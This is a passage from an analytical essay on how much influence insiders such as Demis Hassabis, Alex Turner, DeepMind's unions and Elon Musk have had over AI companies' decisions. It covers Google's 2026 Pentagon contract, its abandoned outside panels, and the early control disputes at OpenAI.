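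Trust of this kind can also grow. Hassabis said that it has to be earned by working with people at Google, as "you rack up successes together". In the terms of the previous section, each success makes the relationship more valuable and so raises the largest gain that Google would give up to preserve it. A chief executive who has watched Hassabis win a Nobel Prize and build the company's main AI models has more to lose by ignoring him than one who knows him only from a tense negotiation.

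He described the change as growing up, for himself and perhaps for Suleyman. They had moved, he said, from being idealists to being realists.

### What became of two outside panels

The two companies' record on outside oversight gives his argument some support. In 2016 DeepMind's health division, which was building an app to warn hospital doctors about patients with kidney injuries, appointed a panel of independent reviewers. They could examine its work and publish their findings, and they did criticise it. In a 2018 report, they pressed the division to be clearer about how it would make money and about its relationship with Google. Later that year DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel ended.

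Google's own attempt was shorter-lived. In March 2019 it announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, before it had met.

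Hassabis can fairly argue that it is much easier to set up a panel than to make it work. The council collapsed in a dispute over its membership before anyone had asked it a question about AI, and a nine-member board for DeepMind could have faced a similar dispute over its three independent members.

But both panels could only advise, and the company that created each one could close it, so they are poor evidence against binding safeguards. If anything, the health panel did its job as a critic, and it ended because the company reorganised and no member had the right to object. Neither company tried the arrangement the founders had asked for, in which independent members would have had votes.

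### The same pressure at the table

Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. In an essay for Transformer, he asked what Hassabis's influence within Google had achieved. He acknowledged that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but Turner thought Google's terms were close to the worst he could have imagined.

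Turner also has a more general objection that does not depend on that contract. Hassabis says that a board would probably fail under serious pressure. Turner agrees, but replies that an insider who takes part in the company's decisions faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives. The insider owns shares in the company and is friends with the other decision-makers. He may also see himself as the one who keeps the company safe, which makes it painful to admit that he hasn't.

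The point about transparency seems especially strong. If a board approves a risky release by five votes to four, the minutes record who voted against it, and a court or regulator can later ask them why. If Hassabis and Pichai settle the same question in a phone call, nobody else may ever learn that it came up. Staff and the public then can't tell whether the seat gives Hassabis any influence over decisions. Hassabis can't fully tell either, because he doesn't know what Pichai would have done without him.

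The incentives are more debatable. An independent director may also have shares and friends at the company, and the studies of friendly boards in the previous section found that many do. But a company can choose directors who have neither. Someone whose influence comes from being a trusted colleague cannot have that independence, because the closeness that lets him speak freely also gives him something to lose.

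Turner also noticed that Hassabis concluded trust was better only after he had tried to get binding safeguards and Pichai had refused. Hassabis may still be right, since people do learn from failed negotiations, but he never had to choose between the two. His preference for trust would be much better evidence if Pichai had offered him the board of nine in 2018 and he had turned it down in favour of a closer working relationship.

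Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached much the same view as Turner in an essay called *Trust is not Governance*. *The Infinity Machine* offers some support for their view. Hassabis's account of trust explains how he gets to take part in a decision, but not what happens when he is overruled. Someone with a seat at the table but no veto can't stop the decision at that point, and can only argue again next time or leave.

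Hassabis is in much the same position as the Vietnam-era officials Hirschman described. If he left, he would lose the influence he stayed to use, and Pichai can see that.

In the spring of 2026 Turner drafted a scheme for reviewing Google's military work that was meant to reduce but not eliminate the need for trust. Google's chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to advise on contracts. They could delay a deal by up to ten days but could not veto it. Executives would keep all their formal powers, but the company would have to disclose any decision to overrule the group in a yearly report to its AI staff, and it could not close the group without giving notice.

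This modest proposal would have met Hassabis's complaint about bright lines fairly well, since the reviewers could judge each case as it arose. But it still relied on the chief scientist, then Jeff Dean, to choose good reviewers. Dean was one of Google's most respected engineers. Axios reported that he left in August 2026 to start a company in which Google will invest. If Google had adopted the scheme, it would now depend on whoever took over choosing the reviewers.

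Hassabis has become less willing to rely on trust where other companies are concerned. In the spring he told an audience that Google was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories (Fortune, 2026). However good his relationship with Pichai, it does not slow down OpenAI. The standards body he proposed in July would eventually bind all the American developers. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the plan, compares the body to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and calls the sale of DeepMind "a cautionary tale".

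The plan fits his views on trust better than it may seem to. A standards body can revise its tests every few months, so it doesn't have to set limits years in advance, and a laboratory that dislikes the results can't dissolve it. Hassabis also used his personal influence to promote the plan. According to Axios, he spent months quietly briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before he published anything. He seems to regard trust as a good way to get rules adopted across the industry, though he no longer asks for similar rules inside Google.

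### From chief executive to chairman

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nobody succeeded him as DeepMind's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years and had been its chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Pichai.

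In a memo quoted by Euronext, Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis gave a similar reason, writing that AGI felt "close at hand". By their account, he has given up administrative work for a more important job.

Some DeepMind staff were less sure. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three current engineers and one former employee. The engineers thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. One of the engineers said some colleagues wondered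 whether he would eventually leave.

Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not moving to Mountain View, that Hassabis had an expanded role and would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research under Kavukcuoglu.

Four anonymous sources may not represent the laboratory, and staff who are unhappy about other things may see a demotion where there isn't one. Still, the announcements fit their account of who now makes the decisions. According to Daily Sabah, Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would be responsible for "all aspects of model development", along with DeepMind's research and the teams behind the Gemini app. Hassabis's new duties are strategy and science. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that DeepMind has not had a chairman separate from its executives before, so there is no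 precedent for what the chairman may decide. The chairman of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but the chairman of a unit inside Google has only as much influence as Pichai gives him.

Hassabis may also have had less influence over daily work than his old title implied. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described the announcement as formalising a move away from management that had already begun. One engineer said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini, whereas Brin, who had come out of retirement to help, was there and closely involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. If the engineer is right, Hassabis had kept his formal role in decisions about models while other people did more of the work that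 shaped the models before those decisions.

Google was under heavy commercial pressure at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. The head of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, told Nolan that Google's best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. In one week in June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

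Threats to leave had become more credible than when the founders were trying to raise $5 billion, because rivals were now eager to hire DeepMind's researchers. Google took these threats seriously enough to offer some staff large bonuses. But the employees who spoke to Nolan said people were leaving for more money, or because they were exhausted or frustrated at being behind. Losing people for these reasons gives a company an incentive to pay more and catch up faster, but little reason to become more cautious.

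Hassabis had said that trust would secure him a place in discussions of safety questions, but that place had always depended on a job that Pichai could change, and Pichai changed it in the reorganisation. Under the plan for a board of nine, Pichai could have made the same change to DeepMind's management without altering anyone's vote. Nothing suggests that he moved Hassabis aside because Hassabis had objected to something on safety grounds.

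Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, eight weeks after the reorganisation, and initially restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether Hassabis influenced the restriction.

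## Google's promise not to build weapons and the 2026 Pentagon contract

DeepMind's founders obtained a weapons ban from Google in 2014. It was more specific than their plans for a safety board and seems to have lasted longer. Google made a similar public promise in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025. In 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose.

### Whether the 2014 promise was a contract

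*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". If so, the promise was a term of the sale, and the sellers could in principle have sued Google for breaking it. The agreement doesn't seem to be public, so the evidence for this is the account of Hassabis, who helped negotiate it.

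Even a clear term would have been hard to enforce. Presumably only DeepMind's former owners had a right to sue. The founders among them would have been suing their own employer, and the investors had already been paid and had little to gain. The wording also became harder to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Gemini comes from the merged laboratory, and Google's lawyers could argue that it isn't DeepMind's technology as the parties understood it in 2014. In practice, the term probably restrained Google about as much as the founders' relationship with the company did.

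### The promises of 2018

Google made its public promise in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google abandoned the project.

That year Google also published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or to directly help injure them, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

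Informal pressure succeeded over Maven. Staff had no vote, but Google gave up work it already had under contract. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, adds that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in the same year. If so, the pressure cost Google a lot of potential revenue, although companies also drop bids they expect to lose. The military continued Maven without Google, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the military has used it to choose targets in the Iran war.

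The principles were company policy, however. Google's executives had adopted them and could rewrite them, and no employee could sue over a change.

Also in 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its three founders and Google's Jeff Dean signed individually. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of" such weapons.

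Nobody can enforce the pledge either, but the people who signed it made a personal commitment. Google could change its principles without asking Dean, but that would not cancel the promise he made.

### From a ban to a judgement

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. Google would consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. In a later interview, he said "nothing's changed about our principles".

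Turner finds this impossible to believe, since Hassabis had announced the changes himself. More charitably, Hassabis may have meant Google's underlying values, and thought a ban written in 2018 had become a poor guide to them. This would fit his general distrust of firm rules.

But the change made the promise much harder to check. An engineer who saw a contract for an armed drone could tell that Google was breaking its old principles. To tell whether it was breaking the new ones, she would have to know how executives had weighed the benefits, and they could always answer that they had weighed them carefully. Turner argues that a principle is useful because people adopt it before they are tempted. He also points out that a company can accept Hassabis's argument about democracies and still refuse some of a democratic government's requests.

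After February 2025, the personal pledge was the only one of the public promises that still had its original wording.

### Looking for one person Google could not lose

Turner's longer essay is the main source for what happened inside Google next. He took part in the events and was angry about how they ended. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he warns that he has left out private conversations, that readers can't verify how he characterises people, and that they should weight his account accordingly. Press reports confirm some of the main events, but most of what is known about his dealings with Dean and Hassabis comes only from him.

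His campaign began in January 2026 over a different issue. Federal agents had shot and killed two people during immigration operations, and he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. He reasoned that the company could cope with losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a handful of stars, and perhaps not even one.

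He chose Dean, who was Google's 30th employee, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had also publicly condemned one of the shootings. When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any-lawful-use contracts, which let the government use a model for any legal purpose with no binding limits set by the supplier. A January 9 memo had given them 180 days to do so. In late February the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic, which refused the terms. In a message on DeepMind's internal discussion channel, Turner urged Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and privately invited them to sign a petition, which had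 about 250 signatures within a day or two.

The petition was addressed to Dean, who probably already agreed with it. Turner wanted Dean to feel that the staff would support him if he confronted Pichai. Several senior employees also told Turner they would back Dean if he took a stand.

Turner did not want the plan to depend on them, though. He worried that Pichai could break up a group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million, and that the others would then lose heart. The ten researchers in the earlier example could be split the same way. Relying on one person would avoid this problem, but the plan would then depend entirely on what Dean was willing to do.

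Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade and helps lead the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a public statement, and the association promised to poll its members. The association issued no statement and held no poll. It told Turner that one reason was the lack of time before Anthropic's deadline, but Google did not sign for another two months. Russell's reputation might have influenced DeepMind's researchers, many of whom share his concerns, if he had spoken publicly about Google.

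### The court brief and the Pentagon's doubts

In March Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Employees of rival laboratories supported the suit in an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of outsiders. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of them. Dean, one of Google's top executives, also signed publicly while the company stayed silent. Turner asked Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company itself. Google never filed one, although Microsoft did.

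On March 18 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Maven, and the signatures on the brief had added to their worry that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. Turner concludes that his campaign probably made the Pentagon more hesitant.

He may be right, though the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Maven alone could have caused much of the worry. But it was the customer who hesitated, and nothing in the report suggested that Google's own leaders had become less willing to sign. A customer who fears a revolt among the supplier's staff also has a reason to ask for terms that leave the supplier no say. Google accepted terms like that less than six weeks later, although nobody has shown a connection to the brief.

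Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry. They said Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an any-lawful-use deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would sign one, citing Google's large government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of giving way when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he persuaded nobody. The managers' trust in Google's leaders may well have been sincere, but it gave them a reason not to apply any pressure.

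### A proposal without an answer

Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17. He brought the 25-page scheme described in the previous section for reviewing military work, and proposed that Dean lead the review group. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner does not disclose the rest of the conversation.

The scheme also included contract language that would have barred the military from using Google's models to choose targets without human control or to profile people indiscriminately, but would have allowed uses such as missile defence. To make the scheme easier to accept, Turner gave Google Cloud, which sells to the government, two of the seven seats on the review group. He also added terms he expected to give up in negotiations, including a right for the group to take a dispute to Alphabet's board. Specialists in military and surveillance law read drafts, and he says they thought well of the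 proposal.

On April 1 he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of the policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. He went back to the two senior staff members, pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline was July 8 and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they never gave him an assessment.

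This is rare evidence of how Hassabis used his position when staff raised a concern about a particular contract. He didn't dismiss the proposal, but as far as Turner knows, he never asked what had become of it. There may be an innocent explanation, since the chief executive of a large laboratory has to delegate, and the policy staff may have been busy with the contract in ways they couldn't discuss. Turner also learned that a senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal. But a proposal that needs the chief executive's support will usually fail if he hands it to people who can leave it unread.

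### What Google signed

News of the contract broke on April 27, and Google confirmed it the next day. Turner found out at 11:45 at night from a group chat. He says Google never announced the deal to its staff.

The full terms are secret. The Information first reported some of the wording, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that it came from an anonymous source. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control".

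"Should not" states an expectation. A lawyer who wanted to bind the Pentagon would have written "shall not" and specified the consequences of a violation. The reported wording also doesn't define "appropriate", and it covers only domestic surveillance.

Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Suppose an officer asks Gemini for a list of 200 targets and a colleague approves each one after looking at it for ten seconds. Google might think this falls well short of appropriate oversight. It could complain, but it could not stop the strikes as long as they were lawful.

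It would probably never find out, either. Turner expects the military to run the models on its own isolated computers, where Google's engineers can't see what anyone asks them. (Google has said only that it provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure".)

Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI, which had already made its own deal, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Some analysts think OpenAI's contract has wide loopholes too, but if OpenAI has described its terms accurately, Google could probably have negotiated better ones.

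A Google spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* called the deal "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and said Google still agreed with the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The company described the contract as an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

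Google was under heavy commercial pressure. It already supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026), so the Pentagon could easily have gone elsewhere. The government had also just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors.

### The letter that came too late

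Google staff also wrote to Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures on this letter, while the Washington Examiner and Turner give more than 600, most likely because people kept signing after the first count. The letter is separate from the petition to Dean, which was two months older and had fewer than half as many signatures.

The dates vary for a similar reason. Staff sent the letter on Monday, April 27, and many outlets covered it on Tuesday along with Google's confirmation of the deal. IBTimes UK (2026) still described the letter on Tuesday as an appeal to reject a deal.

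Some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Turner also signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. By that Monday, the negotiators must have been finished or nearly finished. About seven times as many employees had signed in 2018, when they objected to a contract that Google could drop without losing much other business. Refusing the 2026 contract could have cost Google far more.

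Staff had also become more cautious about protest. In 2024, Google fired 28 people after demonstrations against Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion joint contract with Amazon to supply cloud services to Israel's government and military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had less leverage than at the time of Maven.

### Whether Dean could have stopped it

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. If he had, Turner argues, the contract would contain at least one binding limit.

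This doesn't quite follow. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, so a threat from Dean would have forced Google to choose between him and the deal. Google might have chosen the deal, and the contract would then look the same as if Dean had said nothing.

There is better evidence that a threat would at least have worried Pichai. When Dean and three other leading researchers decided to leave in August to start a company, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them. Dean said the group wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon.

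Whatever his reasons, Dean left more than three months after the contract became public. Google lost a great deal of talent, but his departure could not change terms it had already signed, whereas a threat in March to leave might have changed them.

Hassabis and Legg had signed the same pledge and stayed. They could reply that selling a general-purpose model to an army is different from helping it build an autonomous weapon. Turner answers that Google gave up its ability to tell the difference, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks anyone who stays should either explain how this fits the pledge or say they no longer hold to it.

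### The drone contest

In February, while Turner was gathering signatures, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that a soldier could direct by voice. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review. This is the best evidence that the company still had a working restraint after it dropped the ban. Turner credits Google for withdrawing.

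Google's executives set up the review and can presumably overrule it, so it has no more legal force than the old principles had. It is also unclear whether anyone's personal standing made a difference. But Google gave up a chance at a large prize, which suggests that an established procedure with no legal backing can sometimes block military work.

The drone contest was a much easier case than the Pentagon contract, because a drone swarm's military purpose is obvious and $100 million is a modest sum for Google. With a general-purpose model, the reviewers have to decide before they know how the customer will use it. Once Google has signed an any-lawful-use contract, the military can use Gemini for a new purpose without proposing a new project, so the reviewers may never get another chance to object.

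### From petitions to a union

Before the contract, DeepMind's leaders had asked staff worried about military work to trust them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company encouraged staff to trust its leadership, "but it's all left very broad". In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), another employee said that hundreds of people had signed petitions without result and that questions at staff meetings got "non-answers".

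In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. Only union members voted, so the result does not show what the rest of the staff wanted. Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions on behalf of at least 1,000 staff attached to the London office. The organisers asked Google to end the Israeli and American militaries' use of its AI, restore the ban on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Some discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini but keep their jobs.

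A strike has an obvious advantage over resigning, because strikers can come back to work and strike again.

On May 20 Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this began a period of 20 working days, after which the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union.

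A new law has made that easier. Nwaneke (2026) explains in *Employment Rights Act 2025* that unions no longer have to show at the outset that a majority is likely to support them, and need only a simple majority of those who vote. Unions also gained a right to request access to workplaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices.

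Liguori resigned in October, before the ballot, after concluding that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike that year, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She also published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause. Bad publicity seems to have had some effect, though amending the clause would cost Google much less than giving up a Pentagon contract.

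The ballot had not yet taken place at the beginning of December. It will cover about 1,200 people. If 700 of them vote, 351 votes will be enough to win, but the organisers hope more than half of the whole office will take part.

Winning would not give them a say over military contracts. The unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside collective bargaining, as DeepMind's managers also argue.

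The organisers hope to get round this by asking for the right to refuse work, which they can present as a condition of employment. If Google wrote that right into its contracts with employees, the employees could enforce it in court. It would not let them cancel a Pentagon deal, and Google could give the work to somebody else. But if enough of the people who understand Gemini refused the same project, Google might struggle to deliver it.

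## Elon Musk and OpenAI's founders: influence through money and friendship

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and Elon Musk was its most famous donor. This gave him an advantage that DeepMind's founders and Google's staff lacked, since they had to persuade a company that did not need their money.

OpenAI also grew out of a friendship that had failed to restrain an AI developer. The discussion beneath *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* quotes an interview in which Musk says he and Larry Page used to be close friends. He would stay at Page's house and talk late into the night about AI safety, and he came away thinking that Page didn't take it seriously enough. If that is right, Musk's friendship with the head of Google gave him no influence over the company's AI work, so he funded OpenAI as a rival.

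### What the founders agreed in 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

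By November, the plan was for Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever to sit on the board and elect two outsiders to join them. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, the kind of formal power DeepMind's founders were seeking from Google. Musk did not mention this proposal in his reply. He said the structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Less than three weeks later, he sent Altman a draft announcement describing OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

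The founders relied heavily on one another's word. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He assured Musk that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". OpenAI then raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and, according to its co-founder Greg Brockman, asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". This was almost purely a relational contract, since the researchers promised to stay and OpenAI promised to look after them.

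Musk's funding also depended on a promise. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound hopeless compared with Google's spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

Musk gave far less than the sum he had offered to guarantee. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). The figure used at the 2026 trial was $38 million, just under 4% of the sum. If the guarantee had been a contract, he would have owed roughly $865 million more.

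Musk's formal power came from co-chairing the board, where he had a vote but could not outvote the other directors. The rest of his influence was informal. He could stop donating, take his name off the project or hire its researchers for his own companies. He could also tell the others what he thought, which counted for a lot with people who admired him.

### Four seats out of seven

In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. That July, Sutskever estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Most of the emails and texts from these months come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a selection OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit to support its case. The messages seem genuine, but Musk would have chosen different ones.

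After a meeting on July 13, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August, OpenAI's program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. The negotiations that followed were mainly about who would control the new company.

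Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half the shares and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes.

However, Musk's plan allowed a new director to join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once he had filled his four seats, any two of his directors could have blocked every newcomer, which would have let him keep his four-to-three majority for as long as he liked. He may not have intended this, since he said he was very tired when he wrote the email. He also thought there was almost never "a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal", though if he believed that, it is unclear why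 he needed the majority.

On September 15 Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to house the new business.

### Nine minutes on September 20

Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment and had realised that it was a mistake. They said they had kept quiet about several serious concerns because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

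They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how important control was to him. OpenAI existed partly because Musk feared that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and they did not want to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead.

Musk had evidently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual. This is a good objection to relying on the threat of resignation to restrain an AI developer. In 2017 OpenAI had about 55 employees and could hardly have gone on without Sutskever. A company close to AGI would have money, computers and many applicants, so his resignation would harm it less at the time when he was most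 likely to want to resign.

Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as hard on Altman in the email. They said they had not been able to fully trust his judgments because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They asked why he wanted so much to be chief executive, when his stated reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They still valued him as a counterweight to Musk and admitted that he had held firm on the question of long-term control when they were ready to ignore it. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return within two or three years influence them.

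Musk replied at 2:17, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would no longer fund it until they had firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Within two days Sutskever and Brockman had backed down and agreed to carry on with the nonprofit, but the talks had damaged the friendships. According to notes quoted in the discussion of the email archive, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He wanted ten days away to work out how far he could trust them.

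### Whether the threat protected the mission or Musk's control

Musk's threat to leave delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. The founders needed billions of dollars and had been days away from forming a for-profit company to raise the money, but they did not announce a for-profit arm until March 2019, about 18 months after the threat.

Musk told OpenAI's leaders to keep it a nonprofit or stop using his donations. He can say that the founding purpose required exactly this, but the ultimatum seems mainly to have been a response to losing control, and it protected the nonprofit as a side effect. He issued it nine minutes after his partners objected to his having control, not when they first proposed to make money. He had also been negotiating for a for-profit himself and had registered one the week before.

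Musk may have seen no difference between controlling OpenAI and serving its mission. Someone who thinks nobody else can be trusted with AGI will naturally regard his own control as part of the mission. Sutskever and Brockman feared this because good intentions at the start would not have limited what he could do later.

Sutskever, Brockman and Altman's restraint of Musk was more impressive. They badly wanted to work with him, and Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they would give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if necessary. All three still turned down his terms. Personal ties had nearly produced the opposite result by keeping Sutskever and Brockman silent for weeks. The three also had leverage beyond friendship, because nobody could make them join the new company. Their motives were mixed, since a company that Musk did not control would leave more power for them.

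### Tesla and the departure

Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. In an email described by Entrepreneur, he endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow". He thought Tesla was OpenAI's only hope of competing with Google, though the chance of success was still small. According to OpenAI, he offered a budget of a billion dollars right away.

Joining Tesla would have given OpenAI a parent company, which DeepMind's founders had been trying to escape. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised the concern in September, when Musk seemed likely to buy a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to seek profit for its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla, and the founders declined.

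On January 31, 2018, Musk threatened for the second time to leave OpenAI. He wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, unless things changed, he would reduce his involvement to nearly nothing and say so publicly. Brockman's reply was polite but showed how much weaker the threat had become. He reported some appetite for donations and "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had been talking to. He also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", which was less than a promise to remain one.

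Musk left the board in February and told staff at a farewell meeting to seek billions of dollars a year in their own way. He gave up his only formal power and most of his informal influence at the same time.

Altman kept Musk informed. In December 2018 he told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Musk replied, "Sounds good". Nine days later Musk said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant beside Google, and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI sent him the announcement of its for-profit arm before publishing it in 2019. By OpenAI's account, his only comment was to ask it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

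Musk's goodwill mattered much less to OpenAI once other people offered more money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted about $18 million for extra computing over the following year, and losing a donor as large as Musk would have hurt OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, more than 260 times Musk's total donations. The messages OpenAI selected include some from October 2022 about how to answer a complaint from Musk. The draft reply agreed that the situation "feels bad" and offered him shares, which he had declined before, but it did not offer to change the company's structure.

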